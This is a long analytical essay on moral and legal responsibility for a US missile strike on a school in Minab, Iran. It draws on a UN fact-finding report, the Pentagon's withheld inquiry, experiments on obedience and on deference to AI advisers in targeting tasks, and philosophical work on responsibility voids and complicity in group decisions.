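The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel created by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022, published its findings in September 2026. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026), a republished UN News article, quotes the mission's conclusion that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a second strike the same day in the town of Lamerd, where missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. Centcom said in March that it had launched no strikes into Lamerd that day. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in suppressing protests.

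The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Reuters quoted the mission as saying that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This is a finding of recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk, whether or not anyone wanted to hit a school.

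The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the proof a criminal court would need. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that Iran had not let its members into the country, and that the report as a whole drew on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite imagery, photographs, video and expert advice (UN Geneva, *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran*, 2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission also wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission therefore had good evidence of what stood in Minab, but much less of what American officers knew.

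This weakness matters because the finding depends on awareness, which the mission attributes to "the US". The 2019 analyst knew that the site had changed. The officers preparing the list knew how little time they had, and senior officials knew about the staff cuts. Anyone who knew all of this would have been reckless to approve the strike, but on Bloomberg's account the knowledge was spread among several people, none of whom is known to have had all of it. A state can be answerable for failing to put such knowledge together, but that does not show that any one officer saw a substantial risk and ignored it.

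PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) reports that senior American commanders bypassed database warnings that their intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, although it attributes the claim to CNN. The officials cited by Bloomberg gave a different account, in which staff expected a warning from Maven. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in the database but did not appear in Maven. If a commander saw such a warning and went ahead, that commander could not plead ignorance of the risk, and the mission's word "aware" would apply to a particular person.

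Amnesty International, which examined video and satellite images and interviewed three independent sources, was more cautious. It concluded that the attack was reckless if the attackers had failed in certain ways, such as by not giving civilians effective warning. That wording was safer without access to the American records, but the mission's stronger wording is easier to defend now that the officials have said the target was not verified.

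American officials have mostly responded by denying that the United States intentionally attacked civilians, which the mission did not allege. "The United States does not target civilians," a senior administration official told Bloomberg, citing the continuing investigation. In June President Trump said that "nobody" had purposely attacked a girls' school. Both statements could be true even if the attack was reckless. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

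### The report the Pentagon has not released

The officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March, a preliminary internal review had found that American forces had probably hit the school. Trump nevertheless suggested that month that Iran might have done it, because "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. In July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

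These statements show that the government had not accepted even role-responsibility, which would not have required admitting a crime. They do not prove that the president was hiding what he knew, because it is not publicly known when anyone told the White House.

The full inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, unnamed sources said that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that nobody had made a final decision on the date. A Pentagon official said at the time that the investigation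 was continuing and there was nothing to announce.

More than 70 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth on 8 October to explain civilian deaths in the Iran campaign, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*, a Croatian news report. A week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix what caused them.

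The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill contains a provision by Representative Sara Jacobs that would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report on the Minab strike within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft would also require the release of the report, along with other investigations into civilian harm. In mid-October, negotiators were still working on a combined text.

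The House provision is weak because its 30 days begin only when the report is complete, and the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. The provision would also send the report to a committee rather than to the public. In 1988 the Pentagon published Fogarty's report within months of the Vincennes shootdown, with some names removed. A comparable account of Minab would have to show who last checked the record of the site, what Maven displayed about the record's age, and whether anyone who approved the strike had seen a warning.

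## Experiments on obedience, machine advice and the sense of responsibility

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike may have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the target was sound. An inquiry can establish that this happened once, but not how often people treat software this way, because inquiries mostly examine decisions that ended badly. Psychologists can repeat the same decision hundreds of times, with and without an order or a machine's advice, and measure the difference. But they have to use artificial tasks, such as giving mild shocks to a stranger or sorting pictures of aircraft.

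The results of these experiments are easy to confuse because "less responsible" can mean that someone feels less responsible, acts less carefully, or gets less blame from other people. The major who approved the strike on the baker might feel terrible, and a newspaper reader might blame her entirely, even though she checked everything she could. Another officer might feel no responsibility but still check every address.

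### How an order feels

In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65 percent of volunteers obeyed an instruction to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks to another person, who was only pretending to be hurt. The experiments showed that people obey, but not whether they felt the act was their own. Asking them is unreliable because people tend to describe themselves flatteringly.

*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) used an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own act. In this measure, called intentional binding, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger, so researchers treat a shorter estimate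 as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The differences are small. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the average estimate was 367 milliseconds when people chose for themselves whether to give a shock, and 426 milliseconds when the experimenter decided for them.

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Commanders' sense of agency was also reduced, so they did not gain what the agents lost. This is diffusion of responsibility on a small scale, although volunteers who briefly play commander have none of a real commander's standing duties.

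The 2020 experiments compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Men sat in pairs, and one could give the other a real, painful shock in exchange for money. In some trials he decided freely, and in others an experimenter told him what to do. The two swapped roles halfway through, so both knew how the shock felt. Orders weakened the sense of agency among the students but made no measurable difference among the cadets. It did not matter whether a uniformed captain or a civilian scientist gave the orders.

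A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates, and 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone and treated a larger response as a sign that the participant was processing the result of his action more fully.

| Group | Did orders weaken the sense of agency? | Size of brain response, free choice / under orders (microvolts) |
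|---|---|---|
| First-year cadets | No clear difference | 10.3 / 7.7 |
| Privates | No clear difference | 7.8 / 6.9 |
| Senior cadets | Yes | 10.9 / 10.7 |

Caspar and colleagues conclude that a life of following orders makes even free choices feel like obedience, and that officer training, which stresses accountability, may reverse the effect. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than it appears, because they scored each man's time estimates against his own average, which removes any difference in overall level between men. A cadet who felt fully in control throughout would have scored about the same as one who felt no control at all. The timing data therefore show that orders changed the sense of agency little in privates and new cadets, but not that these men felt little agency to begin with.

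The brain recordings, which were not adjusted this way, support the conclusion better for the privates, whose response was weak in both conditions. But privates also had much less schooling than senior cadets, which can affect the response, and the researchers compared different men instead of following the same ones through training. They did check whether the army simply keeps people with a strong sense of agency. It seems not to, since the first-year cadets who later left had shown a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

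Like civilians, senior cadets felt less agency under orders than when they chose freely, so officer training did not remove that effect. Almost nobody in any group disobeyed, so the data cannot show whether a stronger sense of agency would help a missile crew or a drone pilot refuse an unlawful order. Some people do keep a sense of agency and responsibility under coercion, and *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* concerns its neural basis.

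The effect of machine advice on these feelings is less clear. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which military cadets worked with two AI systems that behaved differently. According to the study's preprint, the cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, while the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. These results come from different comparisons, so they do not contradict each other, but they are a reason not to substitute estimates of milliseconds for what people say about their own responsibility.

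### Advice from a machine that was guessing

A person who feels less responsible might still decide just as well. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested the decisions people made when given worthless advice.

Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the missing symbol from memory. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

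| | In the laboratory (135 participants) | Online (423 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People changed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements even when a plain machine only displayed its verdict in a text box. Those who changed their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept it. Participants were also more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so they deferred to the machine somewhat less often when its verdict supported killing.

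Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants might have noticed the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. That is a little harsh, because someone who thinks she is guessing will expect even a perfect adviser to disagree with her half the time, and nobody told the participants whether their earlier answers had been right. The experiment shows convincingly that uncertain people defer to a machine they know almost nothing about, but it is less clear that each of them was unreasonable to do so.

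The researchers say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they call for tests with military participants. They also propose making people think before they see the machine's advice. This may help, but everyone in these experiments had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

### Aircraft, cadets and the general public

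*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and respondents could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

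People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology. It was about 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. People followed a thoroughly tested human most readily, but they preferred the AI to the human when the adviser was still being tested.

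The 23 percent can't be compared directly with the much higher rate at which Holbrook's participants gave way, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, and people rarely changed an answer it had agreed with, they gave way in roughly 46 percent of disagreements. Respondents could also still see the aircraft's features in the easier rounds, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory.

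The newest military comparison uses the same task. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's tables show that cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of cases and the young civilians in 23 percent, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. They were also more influenced by how well the adviser had been tested. In the text's figures, cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the civilians' rate hardly differed. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets.

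The researchers think West Point's teaching about AI may explain this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice switched less. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most of them could have used a modern chatbot.

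Whether a low rate of switching is good depends on how accurate the software is compared with the person using it. Suppose a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time works with software that is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 284 times, and the software will be right in 207 of those. If the cadet has no other information, he should switch to the software's answer every time they disagree. If the software is right only half the time, he will be right in 77 percent of their disagreements and should never switch.

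Kahn and colleagues therefore looked separately at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where respondents could verify the answer by eye. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9 percent of these rounds, and this rate is a better measure of automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's correct advice. The researchers give the Vincennes as an example, though the officers there seem to have overlooked the computer's altitude reading more than rejected it.

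### Advice about what is right

Besides settling questions of fact, such as the identity of an aircraft, officers have to decide how many civilian deaths a military aim can justify. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine can shift that judgment. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. They then had to choose among five outcomes of an imaginary war. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, with about 6 million deaths, to one in which the civilians died and the soldiers lived, with about 4 million.

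The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Just under half of the cadets in each group changed their answers after this advice, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again. A third of all the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at the start.

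Fewer than 8 percent of the cadets' written explanations amounted to saying that they had followed the assistant, and several cadets advised by a robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. Many gave the adviser's reason as their own, such as that an option would cause the fewest deaths. This makes a machine's influence hard to detect afterwards, because an officer who adopted its argument could honestly report that he had made up his own mind.

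The main weakness is that no group answered the question again without advice, because some people change an answer merely when asked twice. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that advice from an AI and from a person influenced moral choices about equally. But Wolff's participants responded to advice that appealed to moral rules and largely ignored advice to save the greater number. The cadets responded to both, perhaps because they had a graded set of options, or because soldiers are used to counting losses.

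None of this shows that people take less care because they can share the blame with a machine. The nearest evidence comes from *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, a civilian experiment in which participants decided how much money to give to another person and could choose to involve an AI. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, it may not have caused them to give less. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some of them used it as an excuse.

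### Whom observers blame

The philosophers Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Robert Sparrow's case, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. Sparrow thought that holding the weapon responsible made no sense. The results are some evidence against Elish's worry that people blame the nearest human for a machine's failure, though her examples were real accidents in which companies and officials had reasons to blame the operator.

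Tossell and colleagues cite findings that people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful failures to act. The difference shrinks when the robot looks more human. If this pattern also holds for software that only advises, the public would blame the officer more for approving a bad strike the software recommended, and the software more for failing to flag a school.

Small details of a machine's presentation also seem to affect how much people blame it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a simulation in which 32 civilians guided aircraft past enemy fire using an AI teammate's recommendations. They blamed the teammate less when it seemed human and junior. The sample is too small to establish much, but such an effect would be worrying, because a label on a screen is a poor basis for assigning responsibility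 and a manufacturer can choose the label.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that research has reached no consistent conclusion about how people judge the moral decisions of AI. This is partly because a question about who was "responsible" could refer to any of Hart's senses of the word. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, examine judgments of causality, blame and foreseeability separately. This is a better design for studying a chain of people and machines, because a respondent can think that a developer helped cause a death without thinking that anyone could have foreseen it.

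Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots*. Support for military AI fell as the use became more lethal and more automated, and fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in all nine countries. These preferences don't show whether people who want a human to approve each strike would blame that human for a mistake.

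### From the laboratory to a trained crew

Advice changes decisions, whether it comes from a person or a machine, and this is the finding most likely to apply to real crews. It appeared among cadets as well as civilians, and among people who had spent months with the adviser. The exact percentages will not apply, because a battery crew has practised its task, can sometimes call a headquarters, and may have to decide under far greater stress than anyone felt in these experiments.

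Training can make people more or less likely to defer to a machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system. Petrov discounted a report from a system he knew was unfinished, and the West Point cadets likewise gave less weight to an adviser still in testing. Whoever tells a crew how well a system has been tested therefore influences how often the crew will follow it. Anyone who overstates how well it was tested shares the blame for the approvals that result.

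We can learn much less about Minab from these experiments. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Holbrook's robot and the aircraft advisers always gave an opinion when present, so the experiments tested only errors of commission. Staff who took the lack of an alert from Maven as approval would have made an error of omission.

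Applying the results on feelings to a chain of command would be risky. Caspar's experiments had one order, one agent and a victim across the table, while a targeting chain has many people who never see the victim. The soldiers' results also varied with rank, and there is no good evidence that an officer with a weaker sense of agency checks less. We cannot predict what a military inquiry will decide from how volunteers assign blame after reading a short story about a robot, because an inquiry has records, rules and its own interests. The volunteers' judgments may still give some idea of the blame officers expect. An officer who expects more blame for overruling the software than for following it has a reason to follow it, whatever he believes about the target.

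The military participants in these studies were mostly cadets, and none of the studies tested experienced officers using the software they use to approve strikes. An armed force could run that test itself by slipping a few dozen outdated records into an exercise target list, telling half the teams that the software checks for old data, and counting how many wrong targets each group approves.

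## Whether a group's decision can be attributed to its members

The psychologists' experiments mostly tested one person with one adviser, but a strike usually depends on answers from several people. The rule for combining those answers can lead to a decision that most of those people would have rejected. Philosophers and economists have studied such rules in courts and hiring committees. Their work sharpens the problem of many hands, because a group can sometimes do something for which no member seems responsible, even though every member answered honestly.

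### A board that approves what most of its members reject

Suppose three officers sit on a board that reviews proposed strikes. Under its rules, a strike goes ahead if the board finds that (P) the target is military and (Q) the expected civilian harm is within the limit. The officers vote on each question separately, and the majority answer stands.

| | P: is the target military? | Q: is the harm within the limit? | Should the strike go ahead? |
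|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officer B | Yes | No | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Approved |

Suppose a three-member board votes separately on whether a target is military and whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and approves a strike if both questions pass. A answers yes to both. B agrees that the target is military but thinks the bomb will kill too many people in the flats next door. C accepts the level of harm but thinks the building is a clinic. Each question passes two to one, so the board approves the strike under its rules, although B and C both oppose it. A direct vote would have stopped the strike two to one, but the minutes would then show that the board found the target military and the harm acceptable, and still refused. The approval may be correct. If the true answer to both questions is yes, B and C each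 made one mistake, and the other two members outvoted them on it.

A group can reach a decision that its members reject. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit generalised it as the discursive dilemma. In Pettit's example, quoted by Da Silva (2024) in *Responsibility Gaps*, a committee in an employee-owned firm cuts pay to fund safety measures although its members oppose the cut. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, describes a court that could find a defendant liable although none of its three judges thinks he is.

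The two-question board cannot approve a strike that all three officers oppose. Approval takes a majority on each question, which means at least four yes votes in total, but an officer who opposes the strike votes yes on at most one question, so the three cast at most three. With a third question, such as (R) whether the intelligence is recent, approval takes at least six yes votes. If each officer votes no on a different question and yes on the other two, every question gets two yes votes, and the board approves a strike that all three oppose.

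Such results need not be rare. If each officer independently says yes to each question 80 percent of the time, about one in eight of the two-question board's approvals will be a strike that two of the three officers oppose. (Real officers hear the same briefings and agree more often, which lowers the figure.)

Armed forces more commonly give the questions to separate offices. An intelligence office answers P, a collateral damage cell answers Q, and software adds every target with two yeses to the strike list. This avoids outvoting anyone, but nobody judges the strike as a whole, and no office is asked whether the harm is excessive for the particular target. Suppose each office may say yes once it is 80 percent sure. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are right about a target may be only 64 percent, or 51 percent if a third office confirms the date of the intelligence to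 the same standard. With three offices, the strike is then about as likely as not to rest on a mistake, even though every office has done its job.

### Blaming the group itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude that some groups are agents in their own right. A group that has to keep its decisions consistent must sometimes depart from what most of its members think, so its position is more than a summary of theirs. List defines an agent as something that has some representation of how things are, has some aims, and can act on both. A thermostat meets this definition, so he adds that a responsible agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on those judgments, and must have the necessary information and control.

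The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that statements about a group's beliefs were only shorthand for statements about its members' beliefs. List replies that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and he considers this good but not conclusive evidence that they are agents. An air force meets List's conditions fairly easily. It keeps records of what it believes, pursues aims that outlast any commander, and employs lawyers to advise it on what is wrong. Two offices joined by software are a doubtful case, because the arrangement includes no step for judging whether a strike is right. One would have to blame the headquarters that set it up.

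List's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. List warns that our dislike of such a gap in responsibility does not prove that a group can bear the rest. For example, there may be nobody to blame when a freak accident causes a crowd to stampede.

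List's conditions for responsibility concern judgment and control, which he thinks a group can have without feelings. Many people think blame makes sense only for someone who can feel guilt or suffer a punishment, much as Robert Sparrow argued about autonomous weapons. A court or government can punish a group with fines or limits on what it may do. List accepts that groups feel nothing, so he denies them any rights beyond those that serve human interests.

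Fines suit a ferry company better than an air force, because taxpayers would pay the air force's fines. Limits on its powers are more promising. A government could withdraw a headquarters' power to approve strikes on buildings until the headquarters had checked its records. This would protect people whether or not anybody felt guilty, but it would not give a bereaved family a person who understands what he did, which may be what they want most. The reply is therefore convincing about prevention and compensation, but less convincing about blame as most people mean it.

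List also suggests that powerful organisations should have to show they meet his conditions before they receive a licence to operate. A legislature could similarly refuse to fund a targeting process in which nobody judges the whole strike. In List's view, members who carry out, authorise or design a group's actions can still be responsible for their own part, but he sees no reason why their shares should always add up to the group's responsibility.

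### What makes one member responsible

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) called it "too quick" to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short. They restated their conditions for responsibility in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018). On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome, or for some feature of it, if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her act was a cause of it, and she had another reasonable option that was less likely to be a cause.

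They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of acts that was enough to bring about the result. In a 3–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the outcome. But any two votes were enough to decide it, and each vote is a necessary part of such a pair, so all three votes count as causes. Thompson's answer to "someone else would have done it" relies on a similar idea.

For the last condition, let ρ(*F*, *s*) be the probability, by the person's own estimate, that choosing *s* will not make her a cause of *F*. If her choice *s* did cause *F*, she is responsible for it when some other choice *s*′ was safer:

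ρ(*F*, *s*′) > ρ(*F*, *s*)

Officer B said yes to P and no to Q. The board needed his yes on P, so he helped cause the approval. If he expected each colleague to say yes to each question 80 percent of the time, his votes had about a 20 percent chance of helping to cause it, which makes ρ about 0.8. If he had said no to both questions, ρ would have been 1. Under these conditions, B and C are both responsible for a strike they opposed. The same reasoning shows that the three-question board has no responsibility void.

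The argument works only if B may vote no on P while believing that the target is military. Braham and van Hees think such tactical voting is reasonable on a committee, and they attribute Pettit's void to a moral rule against it. They may be right about a hiring committee, but an intelligence officer who reports a barracks as a clinic to stop a strike has falsified a record that other people will use. If his duty forbids that, B and C have no reasonable alternative within the vote. In the two-question case, A still supports approval, so somebody remains responsible. In the three-question case, no member supports approval, so nobody is responsible, which is the void Pettit describes.

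The responsibility void disappears if the officers can object without lying, for instance by refusing to sign or by asking a superior to review the whole case. A board could also add a final question, "Should this strike go ahead?", and require a majority for that too. An officer who voted yes could not use the way the earlier votes were combined as an excuse.

*The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) proves that, in a wide class of procedures where members may vote untruthfully, no responsibility void can arise if the decision rule is monotonic. Roughly, a rule is monotonic if a yes to a given question always pushes the decision the same way whenever it affects the decision. An ordinary strike checklist is monotonic, but a rule for shooting at aircraft might not be. Suppose a battery fires if an aircraft's transponder code and the list of friendly flights disagree. Changing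 one answer to yes could create a disagreement or remove one, so an officer who wants to avoid a mistaken shot has no answer that is safer whatever her colleagues say. Duijf and Van De Putte also show that some non-monotonic procedures leave voids even when members may vote untruthfully. Their main results do not cover rules that require unanimity.

Responsibility voids can also arise without a vote. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends forget to agree on a meeting place and go to different ones, and neither had a choice that made missing the other less likely. Similarly, suppose two batteries lose radio contact and each must choose one of two valleys to guard. Both choose the northern valley, and missiles fly up the southern one and hit a town. If each crew thought the other equally likely to choose either valley, neither is responsible for leaving the south unguarded, though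 the officer who sent them out without a plan for losing contact may well be.

### Answering for part of an outcome

When a group votes to approve or refuse a strike, its members are responsible for only one choice, but many military decisions have several features, such as timing and method. Suppose a colonel and two majors are choosing how to attack a rocket workshop beside an apartment block. They can bomb it tonight, bomb it tomorrow while most of the neighbours are at work, or send soldiers to raid it tonight. Each votes for a different option, and the colonel breaks the tie in favour of their own choice, bombing tonight.

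The major who voted to bomb tomorrow is partly responsible for the use of a bomb, because the raid would have won if she had voted for it, but she is not responsible for the timing. The major who voted for the raid is partly responsible for attacking at night, but not for the bomb. The families in the block are killed because the attack used a bomb and happened at night, and only the colonel is responsible for both.

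Braham and van Hees call this fragmentation. They define it as a situation in which the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. This leaves open whether anyone is responsible for the whole, as the colonel is here. In a worse arrangement, one office chooses the weapon and another chooses the hour. Each is still responsible for the combination if it knew what the other might choose, since the weapons office could have ruled out a night bombing by choosing the raid. But if the weapons office had good reason to be certain that the attack would come by day, and the timing office had good reason to be certain that soldiers would carry it out, then each is responsible for its own choice and nobody is responsible for bombing the block while people slept.

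The theorem shows that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both voids and fragmented responsibility only if it has a dictator, a person who can force any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do. The result does not apply to a bare yes-or-no vote. Without a dictator, some combination of choices will lead to a void or to fragmentation, though the theorem does not establish how often people will make those choices.

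Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmented responsibility than responsibility voids, because voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility. They admit that fragmentation has a drawback. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to have chosen the bomb than to have chosen the hour, and both majors can dispute the answer.

### Majority, unanimity and approval in sequence

As Wellerstein (2019) understands it in *NC3 Decision Making*, the Russian nuclear procedure resembles a majority vote. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each carry a briefcase for authorising a strike, and at least two of them must authorise it. It is unknown whether the president must be one of the two. If all three authorised a strike, each could truthfully say that the missiles would have been launched without his authorisation. Braham and van Hees would still hold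 all three responsible, as they would the American missile crews who cast more launch votes than the system needs.

When a decision must be unanimous, no member can claim that it would have passed without their consent. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists have proposed that an American president should need the consent of the two officials next in line for the office, usually the vice president and the House speaker, to launch nuclear weapons. The president and both officials could then each prevent a launch, so each would be fully answerable for allowing one. Wellerstein cautions that a small group may be prone to groupthink, while the members of a large one may abdicate their individual responsibility. The required consents also have to come from different people. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but when Wellerstein wrote, one man headed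 both.

A chain of approvals looks like a unanimous vote taken in sequence. The analyst, the reviewer and the commander must each approve the strike, so any of them can stop it. Braham and van Hees say that their model covers such chains, which would make everyone who approved responsible for the result. But they assume that each person has the relevant knowledge, and they leave out roles and mutual influence. In a real chain, the reviewer sees that the analyst has already approved and may take this as proof that somebody checked.

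If she had good reason to be certain of it, she saw no chance that her approval would help destroy a school, so she is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's conditions. Everyone after her may have the same excuse. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void. They once thought it too peculiar to worry about but now concede that this argument is weaker outside committees, and it hardly seems peculiar in a targeting chain. For most of the people in the Minab table, responsibility depends on whether they had good reason to believe that someone else, or Maven, had checked the record.

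### The submarine B-59

The best-known story of a veto in a nuclear crisis comes from the Soviet submarine B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American crews were dropping small practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine's crew had no contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was severe. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused.

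The evidence for a formal vote is weak. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, recalled that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the torpedo made ready, then consulted the other two and decided to surface. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing it. Arkhipov, in a 1997 account, placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and the captain might have mistaken this for an attack. Accounts also differ on what the crews' orders allowed and whose consent a captain needed.

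If there was a unanimity rule, Arkhipov's refusal was enough to prevent the shot. He also held this veto partly by luck, because he happened to be travelling on that submarine rather than another in the brigade. If all three had agreed to fire, each would have been responsible for firing. In the popular version, the other two would still deserve blame for voting to fire, even though their votes harmed nobody because Arkhipov blocked the shot.

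If Savitsky alone could decide, Braham and van Hees's conditions make him solely responsible for the choice to surface. Arkhipov has no responsibility under these conditions, because their model does not account for persuasion. This seems wrong, since talking a captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo is important, and an officer who talked him into firing could not excuse himself by saying he had no vote.

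### Foreseeable faults and complicity

Dennis Thompson would look beyond the three-officer board to whoever wrote its rules. He holds officials responsible for contributions whose effects they could foresee, and for failing to fix a faulty procedure. Whoever wrote the rules could easily have worked out that some approvals would lack majority support. If the minutes later showed that one approval in eight went ahead against the wishes of two officers, anyone who read them and had the power to add a final vote would be at fault for not adding it. B and C would share that fault if they noticed the pattern and kept quiet. On this view, people are responsible even in the three-question case, but only for a bad rule, which is a lesser responsibility than one for a particular family's death.

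The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference they made. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that hardly any of them made a noticeable difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds each accountable for the city's destruction because each meant to contribute to it. On his view, the outvoted officers on the board would also be accountable, because they joined it knowing that it approved strikes and that they would sometimes lose the vote.

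Kutz's account may include too many people, even the cook who fed the crews. Kutz can reply that accountability does not always call for the same response, and that a survivor may reproach a bombardier in a way that would be unfair to a cook. His account is harder to apply to mistakes. The crews over Dresden were trying to burn a city, but the staff who prepared the Minab strike were, as far as anyone knows, trying to destroy a naval facility. They intentionally took part in an attack on that site, but their shared plan did not include killing the children. Kutz's view is therefore better suited to harm that results from a deliberate policy, such as a high civilian casualty limit, than to harm that results from an outdated record. Thompson's questions about who could have foreseen the error are more useful in the second case.

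### When the commander owns the decision

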